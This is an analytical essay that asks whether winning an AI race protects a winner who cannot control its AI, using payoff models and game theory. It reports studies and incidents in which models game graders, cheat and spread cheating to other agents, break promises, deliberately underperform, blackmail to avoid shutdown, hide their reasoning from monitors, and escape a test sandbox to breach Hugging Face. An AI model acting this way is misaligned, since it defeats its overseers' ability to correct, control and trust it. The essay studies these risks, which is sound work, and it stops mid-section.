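# Whether winning an AI race protects the winner if the AI cannot be controlled

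## The argument that a rival will build it anyway, and what it assumes

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody is known to have built it, but several leading AI companies are trying to. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecasts have moved closer since then (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026), and many people now expect AI that matches the most competent humans within a decade. Superintelligence might follow soon after, because AI systems already do part of the work of building their successors. A book review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, mentions this route and adds that no law of physics prevents silicon minds from surpassing biological ones.

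People who doubt that anyone could control such a system have proposed slowing or stopping its development. The usual reply, known as the replacement argument, is that restraint is pointless or dangerous because a rival will build the system anyway, rule with it, and replace whoever held back.

### The argument, premise by premise

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made the argument about both companies and countries in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast," he wrote. And if every company in the democracies stopped, "then authoritarian countries would simply keep going."

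When American politicians make this argument, the rival is mostly another country. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that the United States could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its edge to China, according to a Reuters report that Qi (2026) cites in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times. Two years earlier, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued at length that democracies should win the AI race. Hunter Ash put the argument more bluntly in a social-media post reproduced in the essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026): "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button."

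None of these people sets the argument out in steps. Written in full, from the point of view of one side in the race, it needs something like five premises:

1. Superintelligence is possible, and more than one company or country could build it.
2. If our side holds back, a rival will build it anyway, and not much later than we would have.
3. Whoever has it first gains a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overrule all rivals.
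4. Whoever builds it first decides what it does.
5. What a rival would do with it is much worse for us than what we would do with it.

People who make this argument conclude that we should try to win the race, because holding back would mean losing our say over our own future and gaining nothing.

How convincing each premise is, and what it means, depends on who is racing. Between companies, premise 2 is easy to believe, since several firms work with similar methods and hire from the same pool of people. Premise 3 is harder to take literally, because a company that falls behind loses customers and influence over how the industry behaves but is not conquered. Premise 5 usually becomes the claim that the other firms are less careful. Between the United States and China, premise 3 makes the prospect of losing frightening, and premise 5 is about living under an authoritarian state, but premise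 2 is open to dispute. Rendall and colleagues, for instance, do not think that China yet appears bent on racing to superintelligence.

The argument also comes in a cautious form. Amodei's January essay recommends denying autocracies the chips and chip-making equipment they need, then using the time gained to build more carefully, rather than building as fast as possible. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei was calling for industry-wide pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. But he still makes the replacement argument, warning that not building the technology may simply put it in the hands of authoritarian powers.

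### Where control comes in

Premise 4, the control premise, is the assumption that whoever builds the AI first decides what it does. People who make the replacement argument rarely state it, and for most weapons they wouldn't need to, because a rifle, a tank or an atomic bomb has no aims of its own. Weapons can explode in storage, be captured or provoke a war, but a person still decides where to point them. (Germs that infect the army that releases them are one exception.) So in an ordinary arms race, the side that comes first gets something it can use to protect itself, at least until the others catch up.

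Rendall and colleagues identify two dangers of an AI race that are familiar from earlier arms races, that a rival overtakes you and that the race sets off a war. The new danger is losing control of the AI itself. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, contrasted AI with ordinary technology in a 2025 paper, "Control Inversion", which Clark (2025) quotes in the newsletter *Import AI 435*. Aguirre argues that a tool gives power to the person who holds it, while an AI that acts increasingly on its own takes power away from that person, so a race to build one is self-defeating.

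Misaligned AI is AI that pursues goals its builders did not intend. It can arise because developers train modern systems by rewarding the behaviour they want, rather than by writing in goals directly. The rewards depend on what a system does, not why, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training but different behaviour in situations the training did not cover. The main worry, as Rendall and colleagues describe it, is harm as a by-product, for example because the system uses up resources that people need, even if it is not hostile to anyone. Almost any goal also gives a system a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it would achieve very little once off. A superintelligence might prevent a shutdown by copying itself across the internet or by persuading its operators to leave it on.

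If it succeeded, the result would be loss of control, meaning that no human group, including the builder, could direct or stop the AI. Everyone would then suffer displacement, the lasting loss of a group's power over its own future. A rival with an obedient superintelligence could also displace a country, and the replacement argument covers only this kind of displacement.

Both the threat and the promise in the argument depend on the control premise. A rival can rule us with its AI only if the AI obeys the rival, and our own AI can keep us safe only if it obeys us. Ash's post is unusual in stating this condition openly. He writes that the side that waits is doomed if the other team builds the AI in secret and has also achieved decent alignment. Without the control premise, both the threat and the promise fail. The bleaker claim that somebody will build the AI whatever we do still stands,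 because it rests only on premises 1 and 2. That claim may well be true, but it gives us no reason to want to build the AI ourselves.

### Four outcomes and some notation

Once somebody builds a superintelligence, a side in the race faces one of four outcomes:

- its own AI, under its control;
- a rival's AI, under the rival's control;
- its own AI, out of control;
- a rival's AI, out of control.

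The replacement argument compares the two outcomes in which people can control the AI, whether one side builds it or its rival does. It leaves out the two in which nobody can. Those two are the same for everybody, because if no human group can direct or stop the AI, it makes no difference to anyone's prospects who built it. An escaped AI might keep some trace of its makers' values and be a little kinder to them or to the things they care about, but that would be a matter of luck and would not amount to control.

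A little notation helps to keep track of this. Let p be the probability that the first superintelligence escapes its builder's control. Take a world in which nobody builds one as the zero point, and measure everything else from there. W is the value of winning with control. L is the value of a rival winning with control; it is lower than W, and anyone who fears the rival will put it below zero. D is the size of the loss that everyone suffers if control fails, so that loss of control counts as −D. Supposing that somebody does build, and that p is the same whoever it is, the expected values are:

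- coming first: (1 − p)W − pD
- coming second: (1 − p)L − pD

The term pD appears in both lines. To illustrate its effect, suppose W is 10, L is −10 and D is 100. If control is certain (p = 0), coming first is worth 10 and coming second −10, and the replacement argument looks very strong. If the odds of keeping control are even (p = 0.5), coming first is worth −45 and coming second −55. The winner still does better than the loser, but both do far worse than if nobody had built anything. If control is sure to fail (p = 1), both get −100.

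W also assumes that winning with control settles the matter, which is not obvious. In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern asks people who favour racing what they would do after winning. Suppose that the United States gets there a year ahead of China and China then starts a crash programme. The United States could sabotage the programme by hacking, bomb it, sell China a licence, or enjoy a year of rapid growth and let China catch up. Gwern complains that nobody says which it should choose. The LessWrong essay *AI researchers don't understand the state* makes the same point about companies. Unless the winning firm prevents everyone else from building AI irresponsibly, somebody can release a misaligned system a month later and the victory is worth nothing. But a firm able to prevent that would need power over every government, and governments are unlikely to let a firm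 acquire it. So p, which covers only the first superintelligence, may understate the danger to the winner.

### The strongest form of the objection

If the AI displaces its builder, coming first does not make the builder safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute hold the most extreme version of this view. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. On their view, in the notation above, p is close to 1 for every builder, and W and L hardly matter because nobody will receive either.

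They apply this to racing in the book's online supplement, under the question *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?* They argue that modern methods do not produce AIs that do what their operators intend. Learning to make such AIs would normally take a great deal of trial and error, but after the first serious error with a superintelligence there would be no chance to try again. Nobody has a theory that could replace that practice, either. They compare AI developers with the operators at Chernobyl, who had careful safety manuals and a reactor that physicists understood well, yet the reactor still exploded. AI developers, they argue, have not reached even that standard. "The AI's preferences aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest," they write, so they conclude that good intentions do not help and it does not matter who wins.

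This combines a weaker claim, that an AI's goals do not depend on who built it, with a stronger one, that those goals will lead it to kill everyone. The objection to racing needs only the weaker claim, plus the modest assumption that an AI with goals nobody chose is unlikely to leave people in charge. Even so, the objection applies to present methods, and it leaves room for a builder who finds better ones or has time to make them work. Amodei disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares on this point. He thinks that an extra year or two of alignment work on today's models could greatly reduce the risk, or in other words that developers can lower p. Rendall and colleagues call none of the bad outcomes a foregone conclusion, and they quote a 2023 review of the evidence that found it hard to be extremely confident in either direction.

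However, p does not have to be near 1 for the objection to hold. At any substantial p, the winner of the race risks being displaced itself.

The replacement argument also has an internal tension. In *The Race to What?*, a reply to Amodei's September essay, Bauschard (2026) notes that wars normally depend on manufacturing, energy, alliances, logistics and much else, and asks why, if AI will be powerful enough to override all of these, we should assume that the United States will still control it. Premise 3 requires an overwhelmingly strong AI, but the stronger the AI is, the harder premise 4 is to believe. Both premises could still be true if an AI can be strong enough to overrule a nuclear-armed state yet weak enough for its owner to manage, or if alignment works at any strength. Anyone who relies on the replacement argument is assuming one of these possibilities and should say which.

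### Winning may not protect, and neither may holding back

Even if winning does not protect the winner, it doesn't follow that holding back protects whoever holds back. People often treat these as one claim, but it is quite possible that neither winning nor holding back gives any protection.

Suppose the United States stops, China carries on, and the Chinese developers lose control of their AI. Americans are displaced along with everybody else, and their restraint does not protect them. In the notation, a side that holds back gets zero only if all the others do too. If a rival builds anyway, the side that held back gets (1 − p)L − pD, the same as if it had raced and lost.

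If a superintelligence built *anywhere* kills everyone, one country cannot save itself by abstaining. Yudkowsky and Soares do not suggest that it could; they want a treaty. In the supplement's section *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they say a ban would need real monitoring and enforcement, because some governments might not see the danger and continue. *Resources for Chapter 13*, also in the supplement, discusses why a ban has to be global. Bauschard, who is much less alarmed but also doubts the control premise, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

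People on both sides of the debate who argue carelessly draw conclusions that don't follow. Some advocates of racing show that stopping alone would not save us, then conclude that racing would. Some critics show that the race may have no winner, then conclude that we should drop out whatever our rivals do.

What holding back achieves depends a good deal on how the rival responds, but premise 2 treats the rival's behaviour as fixed. An equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no side gains by changing its own choice alone. Drivers who all keep to the right are in equilibrium, and so are drivers who all keep to the left. The replacement argument in effect claims that racing is the only equilibrium. But the rival may be reasoning about us as we reason about it. If each side is racing only because it expects the other to, premise 2 is true for as long as both believe it, and joint restraint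 might also be an equilibrium. Whether it is depends on p, W, L and D.

One side's restraint can also slow the other side down without any agreement between them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers about six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that the gap would be thirteen to fourteen months if they could not follow so closely. According to the article, they save effort by training on the outputs of American models, copying methods that American labs have already shown to work, and picking up whatever leaks, so they have less to draw on if American labs slow down. The article concludes that limiting American companies' computing power or research methods would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it, and that delaying the release of finished models might leave the gap about the same. If this is right, premise 2 as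 usually stated is too strong, and the United States could slow down somewhat on its own without China overtaking it. That would not by itself lower p, but it would give American developers more time to try to lower it.

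## Whether developers control the systems they build

Extra time helps only if developers can use it to lower p. Nobody can measure p directly, because no superintelligence exists to test. But researchers can test whether today's models do what their developers intended, and whether the methods for correcting them keep working as the models grow more capable. They ran many such tests in 2025 and 2026. On several occasions, models also acted against their developers' intentions outside those tests.

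### Why training can produce the wrong goals

A modern model first learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to do more of whatever scored well. The grader might be a set of tests that the model's code has to pass, or another AI that scores its essays.

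Rewards of this kind can produce the right behaviour without the right goal. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right, and when the researchers moved the coin, it ran past it. A program for spotting pneumonia on X-rays learned to recognise which hospital had taken the picture. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions both cases, along with a more worrying one in which a model learns to aim at the grader's approval. The paper calls such a model a reward-seeker.

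A model that seeks reward and one that shares its developers' aims behave the same way as long as the grader rewards the right things, so developers can't tell from high scores which one they have built. More training may not help, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward gets full marks, leaving nothing for training to correct. The difference would show only when the grader was missing, mistaken or no longer able to affect the model, as would be the case with a superintelligence that nobody could switch off.

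Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models can go through identical alignment training (training meant to make a model's aims match its developers' intentions) and come out with different values, depending on which description of the intended character each was trained on beforehand. The examples of good behaviour did not by themselves determine which values the model learned. This is partly good news, since developers can also adjust the description.

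Tests have a similar problem, because a model that can detect that it is being tested may behave differently in use. Højmark and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated a choice between the grader's wishes and the user's as a test, and sided with the user for that reason. They also cite a case at Anthropic in which a model obtained the answers to a task without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Models also do not always write such reasoning down. Anthropic's researchers examined Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity during training and found signs that it was taking account of a grader in around 5% of the episodes they sampled, including some where neither the instructions nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

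### Models that side with the grader

Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, devised a way to test whether a model seeks reward or follows its developers. They train two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos, news articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader likes one thing and OpenAI's leadership likes the opposite. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are swapped. The documents describe only what each party wants and never show an AI acting on it, so the model has no behaviour to imitate. If the two copies then behave differently, the difference shows whose wishes the model follows.

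The researchers began with trivial matters, such as whether code should use single or double quotation marks. They applied the method to four snapshots from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, which included no safety training, and averaged the results over 14 coding tests. Later snapshots favoured the grader more than earlier ones, whether the documents set the grader against users, leadership or an invented European law. When the documents set users against leadership instead, the balance changed comparatively little over the run. This suggests the model had become more attentive to graders in particular, rather than to documents in general.

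They then tried the method on honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but it could complete the task only by using it. A late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time if it had read that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% if it had read that the grader rewards honesty. An early snapshot broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

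Of the experiments described here, this one bears most directly on the control premise. It tests a model's reasons as well as its behaviour, and it suggests that a kind of training companies are rapidly expanding can make those reasons worse. But the evidence comes from one run of one family of models, the snapshots were not finished products, and the tasks were short. The size of the effect also varies widely. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained two other models to cheat on programming tests, and Højmark and colleagues measured how far each favoured the grader on one point of coding style. That training raised the gap from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in the other.

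### Cheating that spreads from one agent to another

Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how work is graded. Most research on it has looked at one model at a time, although companies increasingly use teams of AI agents (models that use tools and act with little human direction). *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, on what happens when agents can see each other's work. The agents were given programming problems with one faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the faulty test, or report the fault.

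When agents based on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of the agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents who then saw those cheats in the team's records also cheated. Adding one sentence to the instructions, saying that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted, raised cheating among agents working alone from 4 in 68 to 30 in 68.

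Vaid also built networks of 256 agents and planted a single cheater in each. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Some of the results are more encouraging. When the agents in these networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 of them obeyed the rule. In a team experiment, a cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, but only 2 of 80 after honest agents had posted two warnings. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Developers can evidently produce a model that behaves well in this setting, although Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

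Although an agent cheating on a programming problem would not cause anyone to lose control of the world, the experiments matter for p because they show how a developer could carefully test a model one copy at a time and still be wrong about what many copies will do together. Rendall and colleagues point out that AIs that can copy themselves could come to far outnumber people.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

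In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. It ran the tests in an isolated environment and switched off some safeguards to see the models' full capabilities. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then attacked OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Metz explained in Bloomberg (*AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*, 2026) that the models were looking for secret information that would help them with the test. Hugging Face said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole break-in, and that the company had detected and analysed it largely with its own AI.

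OpenAI describes the models' actions as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test. People who worry about misaligned AI mostly expect harm of this kind, and the models pursued the goal they had been given in a way that OpenAI had tried to prevent. OpenAI's account does rule out the most alarming explanation, that the models wanted to be free. The testers had also asked for ambitious hacking, though not against another company. There had been earlier signs of trouble, when agents communicated with one another in unexpected ways in May and caused an outage in an internal system in early July.

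OpenAI maintains in its report that the safeguards in its products would have identified the activity as unsafe. If so, the fault lay in how the company ran its tests, which it can improve. This is only partly reassuring, because the first superintelligence would also be trained and tested before it became a product.

Anthropic has had the same problem as OpenAI. When it investigated incidents in which Claude models took harmful actions on the real internet, it found two recurring faults. Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it would do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task, which Anthropic calls recklessness. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, investigate independently.

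### Whether better training carries over to new situations

If developers can correct such faults, and the corrections hold in situations they did not foresee, p may be low or at least falling. The most encouraging results come from Anthropic. In 2025 the company put models from several developers into fictional dilemmas, and some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced this behaviour in Claude.

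Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in situations like those in the test cut its rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its values and reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. More examples of this kind lowered it to about 1%.

Then they tried conversations quite different from the test. In these, a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. A small set worked as well as a set of test-like examples 28 times its size, and did more to improve the model's behaviour in a broader assessment. Most of the benefit came from one step, in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should act and why. Without that step the rate was 19%. In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced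 blackmail from 65% to 19%.

These fairly simple methods produced large improvements, which extended to situations the training had not covered. This supports Amodei's view that further alignment work could lower p. But Kutasov and colleagues also report that training a model on examples like the test improved its score on that test without improving its behaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, yet it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A low score may therefore mean either that the developers have fixed a fault or that the test can no longer detect it.

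Seven months later Lindsey (2026), writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* for the Anthropic team that studies how models work inside, was less hopeful. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be true, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many variants, were surprised by several of the results, and recommend the methods that turned out well. Developers can find training that generalises, but they seem to find it by trial and error. That leaves them open to Yudkowsky and Soares's objection that developers would get no second try with a superintelligence. Whether the objection succeeds depends on how much of what developers learn from weaker models applies to stronger ones, and nobody has been able to test that across a gap as large as the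 one between current models and a superintelligence.

### AI that helps to build its successors

All of this assumes that people have time to study one model before the next arrives, and they are getting less of it. In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which it had access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

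The company's own statements support this. Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks at Anthropic, according to a critic whose list of complaints the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, and the company warned in its stock-market filing that it might "imminently" meet it, thezvi reported in *AI #193* (2026). By 10 November, Anthropic stated in the filing that it had met the threshold, though based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. The pace could increase much further. Rendall and colleagues note that in the 2023 survey mentioned earlier, more than half of the experts gave at least even odds that technology would be advancing more than ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

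Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, considers an arrangement in which AI designs better AI and people approve each step. Conitzer, a computer scientist and game theorist, compares these people to a judge deciding on bail who sees that a computer program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". Experienced judges already tend to defer to such programs, even though the programs are simple and the judges know the subject well. Overruling an AI would be much harder if it understood the subject far better than its overseers did and assured them that its even more capable successor was safe. The overseers might keep approving steps long after they had stopped understanding them.

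Developers would then have to trust the AI's account of its own work. Work by Vaid and by Højmark and colleagues gives reasons for caution, because a model that aims to satisfy a grader will also aim to satisfy whoever approves the next design. If it can satisfy them without solving the underlying problem, its successor may inherit its faults.

One of the main ways developers check on models is getting weaker. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it, or have other models read it, to look for signs of trouble. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI reports that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team is working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly, and considers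 them increasingly urgent.

Perhaps AI could do the alignment research as well. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents at Anthropic had reduced ten kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. If automated alignment research can keep up with automated AI development, faster development need not make AI harder to control. But people already knew how to measure these failures, so the agents could use a score to check whether their methods worked. No such score exists for faults that nobody has noticed or goals that a model conceals.

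Conitzer would welcome some help of this kind but calls fully automated alignment research a contradiction in terms. Before people hand over the job entirely, they have to align the system that will take it over, and they have to get that last piece of alignment work right by themselves. Conitzer doubts that they can, partly because experts do not agree on what they are preparing for. At a meeting in October 2026, Conitzer's working group tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to let AI improve itself. The suggestions ranged from fixing computer security to making sure that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer attributes this range to the different outcomes people had in mind. Some imagined a stronger version of present AI, some an AI that runs its own factories, and others an AI whose thinking people could not follow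 at all. In that last case, even a well-meaning AI could hardly ask people for instructions, because they would not understand the question.

### The case that control will hold

There is still a reasonable case for optimism. In ordinary use, AI systems mostly do what people ask. Even in Vaid's experiments, where agents could earn full marks only by cheating, more than 90% of agents working alone followed the rules. Researchers have also found serious faults and then greatly reduced them, sometimes within months. Claude Opus 5.5's perfect record in the same experiments suggests that better models are not just better at hiding misconduct.

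The faults also fall far short of a takeover. Breaking a promise in order to finish a programming task, or breaking into a company to get test answers, is short-sighted, and in the Hugging Face case the victim noticed and the developer investigated. To displace its builder, an AI would have to pursue a long-term plan, keep it hidden and defeat people trying to stop it. None of the studies above found a model doing that. According to thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR's review questioned the methods of Anthropic's latest risk report but agreed that the present risk is low.

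Why a model seeks reward also matters. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect another aim, for instance by avoiding changes to itself, but their method cannot identify which kind a model is. The first kind might be manageable for as long as people did the grading, although in the extreme case it might try to seize control of the grading. The second would have no reason to behave once the grading stopped. Evidence of reward-seeking therefore does not show that p is close to 1.

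Evidence of good behaviour has a similar weakness. Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to share its aims or merely to please graders. If both kinds of model are almost certain to pass a test, then passing it, even many times, leaves the odds roughly even. The developer needs tests on which the two would behave differently, but few exist. Højmark and colleagues' method is one, but they are unsure whether it will keep working, because a more capable model might realise that somebody had tampered with its beliefs.

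It is also hard to interpret how far today's models are from a takeover, because they may not be aiming for one or may be unable to carry one out. The optimists have a strong argument if the models have no such aim. But if the models lack only the ability, they will gain it as they improve, and Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they were.

Outside assessors have only just begun to examine, from within the companies, whether developers control their systems. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including Apollo Research. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi, 2026), Apollo will examine whether training has encouraged OpenAI's models to work against their developers, whether hard testing can provoke them to do so, whether they have tried to do so during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal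 it. A developer would want good answers to all four questions before claiming to control its current models, let alone a superintelligence.

### What experts think p is

That 2023 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, also asked some researchers how likely it was that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 19%. Other researchers, asked about the same outcome from AI advances of any kind, gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16%. The outcome cannot be more likely from one cause than from all causes combined, so the wording must have affected the answers, and the figures are rough at best.

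Forecasters outside the field tend to be less worried. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists and people with a record of accurate predictions spent months debating the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among the specialists and 0.38% among the forecasters, and the debate did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer. Extinction is a narrower outcome than loss of control, so the same people might have given higher figures for loss of control.

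None of these questions asks for p itself, because none takes it as *given* that somebody builds a superintelligence. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith came closer in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by splitting the danger into steps and estimating each one. Carlsmith put a 65% chance on it being possible and affordable by 2070 to build AI that plans and acts strategically at a high level. Given that, the steps were:

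- strong incentives to build such systems (80%);
- aligned systems being much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use (40%);
- some misaligned systems seeking power in damaging ways (65%);
- this growing until humanity permanently loses its power (40%).

The four steps after the 65% multiply to about 8%. Carlsmith's overall estimate, which includes every step, was about 5% until he raised it to more than 10% in 2022.

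Yudkowsky and Soares give the highest estimate, putting p close to 1 in their 2025 book. The estimates range from below 1% to near certainty, and all of them predate the 2026 experiments and incidents described above. With the illustrative values used earlier (W = 10 and D = 100), winning the race is worse for the winner than a world without superintelligence if p is above about 9%. These experts disagree about whether p is that high, with many on each side.

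## How a loss shared by winner and loser changes the choice to race

No side can prevent superintelligence on its own, because its rival could still build it. Game theory is the mathematics of decisions like this one, whose results depend on what others decide.

If everyone suffers when the winner loses control of its AI, the race may be a game in which joint restraint is stable. Many people who favour racing assume a different game, in which restraint is unstable. Aschenbrenner, in a passage that *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reproduces, argued that any agreement to hold back would be extremely unstable. A country a few months behind might stay behind for good, so each side would be tempted to break the agreement and would fear that the other was about to. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) model this view as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing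 is each side's best choice whatever the other does, though both prefer joint restraint. They then reject the view.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In the prisoner's dilemma, police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both betray than if both stay silent.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, by the philosophy teacher Vaughn Papenhausen, illustrates the prisoner's dilemma with nuclear weapons. In its example, weapons cost 1 to build, and a country that has them can take 2 from one that doesn't. A country that arms alone gains 1, and its victim loses 2. If both arm, neither can take anything, and each loses the 1 it spent. Arming is better whether the rival is unarmed (1 rather than 0) or armed (−1 rather than −2), so both arm and end up at −1, although both would have stayed at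 0 if neither had armed.

The decision to use the weapons is different. Suppose each country can retaliate after an attack, but attacking first weakens the retaliation. Papenhausen gives each side 0 if neither attacks and −4 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets −2 because its rival retaliates, and the rival gets −5. Each side's best choice is therefore to do whatever the other does. This is a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a rabbit alone. Each hunter goes for the stag if he trusts the other to turn up, and for rabbits if he has doubts.

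In a prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both sides to race. A stag hunt has a second equilibrium, in which both hold back, and both sides prefer it. An agreement to hold back therefore needs a way to punish cheating in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side would gain by it. In a stag hunt, neither side would gain by cheating on the agreement, so each mainly needs good reason to believe that the other is holding back too.

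In his post, Ash denies that AI resembles the nuclear standoff. He argues that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but building a superintelligence is the same act as "firing" it, so a side that holds back has nothing to retaliate with. He thinks deterrence could work only if p were well above 50%. Papenhausen's model of the AI race tests that figure.

### The payoffs in an AI race

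Two sides each choose to race or to hold back. If both hold back, neither builds the AI and both get 0. If only one races, it always comes first, and each side gets the expected value given earlier for its place. If both race, each comes first half the time. Papenhausen also assumes that losing is exactly as bad as winning is good, because the winner takes something from the loser. For example, let W be 1, L be −1 and D be 9, so losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good.

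| We | Our rival | Our expected payoff | If p = 5% | If p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| race | holds back | (1 − p)W − pD | 0.5 | −1 |
| hold back | holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| race | races | (1 − p)(W + L)/2 − pD | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| hold back | races | (1 − p)L − pD | −1.4 | −2.6 |

At 5%, racing is better for us whatever the rival does. It gets us 0.5 rather than 0 if the rival holds back, and −0.45 rather than −1.4 if the rival races. But the rival reasons the same way, so we are in a prisoner's dilemma, where both sides race and get −0.45 each, though both would have got 0 by holding back.

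At 20%, the game becomes a stag hunt, and each side should do what it expects its rival to do. Against a rival that holds back, a side gets 0 by holding back too and −1 by racing. If the rival races, racing is still better, at −1.8 rather than −2.6.

The change happens where racing alone stops being better than joint restraint, which is where (1 − p)W equals pD. Solving for p gives the crossover:

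p* = W / (W + D)

With W at 1 and D at 9, p* is 10%. (The earlier figure of 9% comes from the same formula.) The crossover falls as losing control becomes worse relative to the benefit of winning. If D is 99 times W, the crossover is 1%. It reaches 50% only if D is no larger than W, so Ash's figure in effect implies that permanent loss of control would harm a country no more than victory would help it. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, finds the same hidden assumption in the usual case against a moratorium. The essay calls loss of control a "public cost" because it falls on both the developer and the rival.

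Papenhausen points out that because L does not appear in the formula, fear of what a rival would do with its victory can never turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. If both sides hold back, neither rules the other, so only the prospect of winning could tempt a side to cheat. This is a problem for the replacement argument, which relies heavily on premise 5, the claim that a rival's victory would be terrible.

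Papenhausen also notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more, and concludes that, given the company heads' own views, cooperation with China should be possible in theory. That conclusion depends on how bad losing control would be (D) as well as how likely it is (p). Someone who puts the risk at 10% is at the crossover if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and well below it if losing control is only as bad as winning is good.

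### How much trust restraint requires

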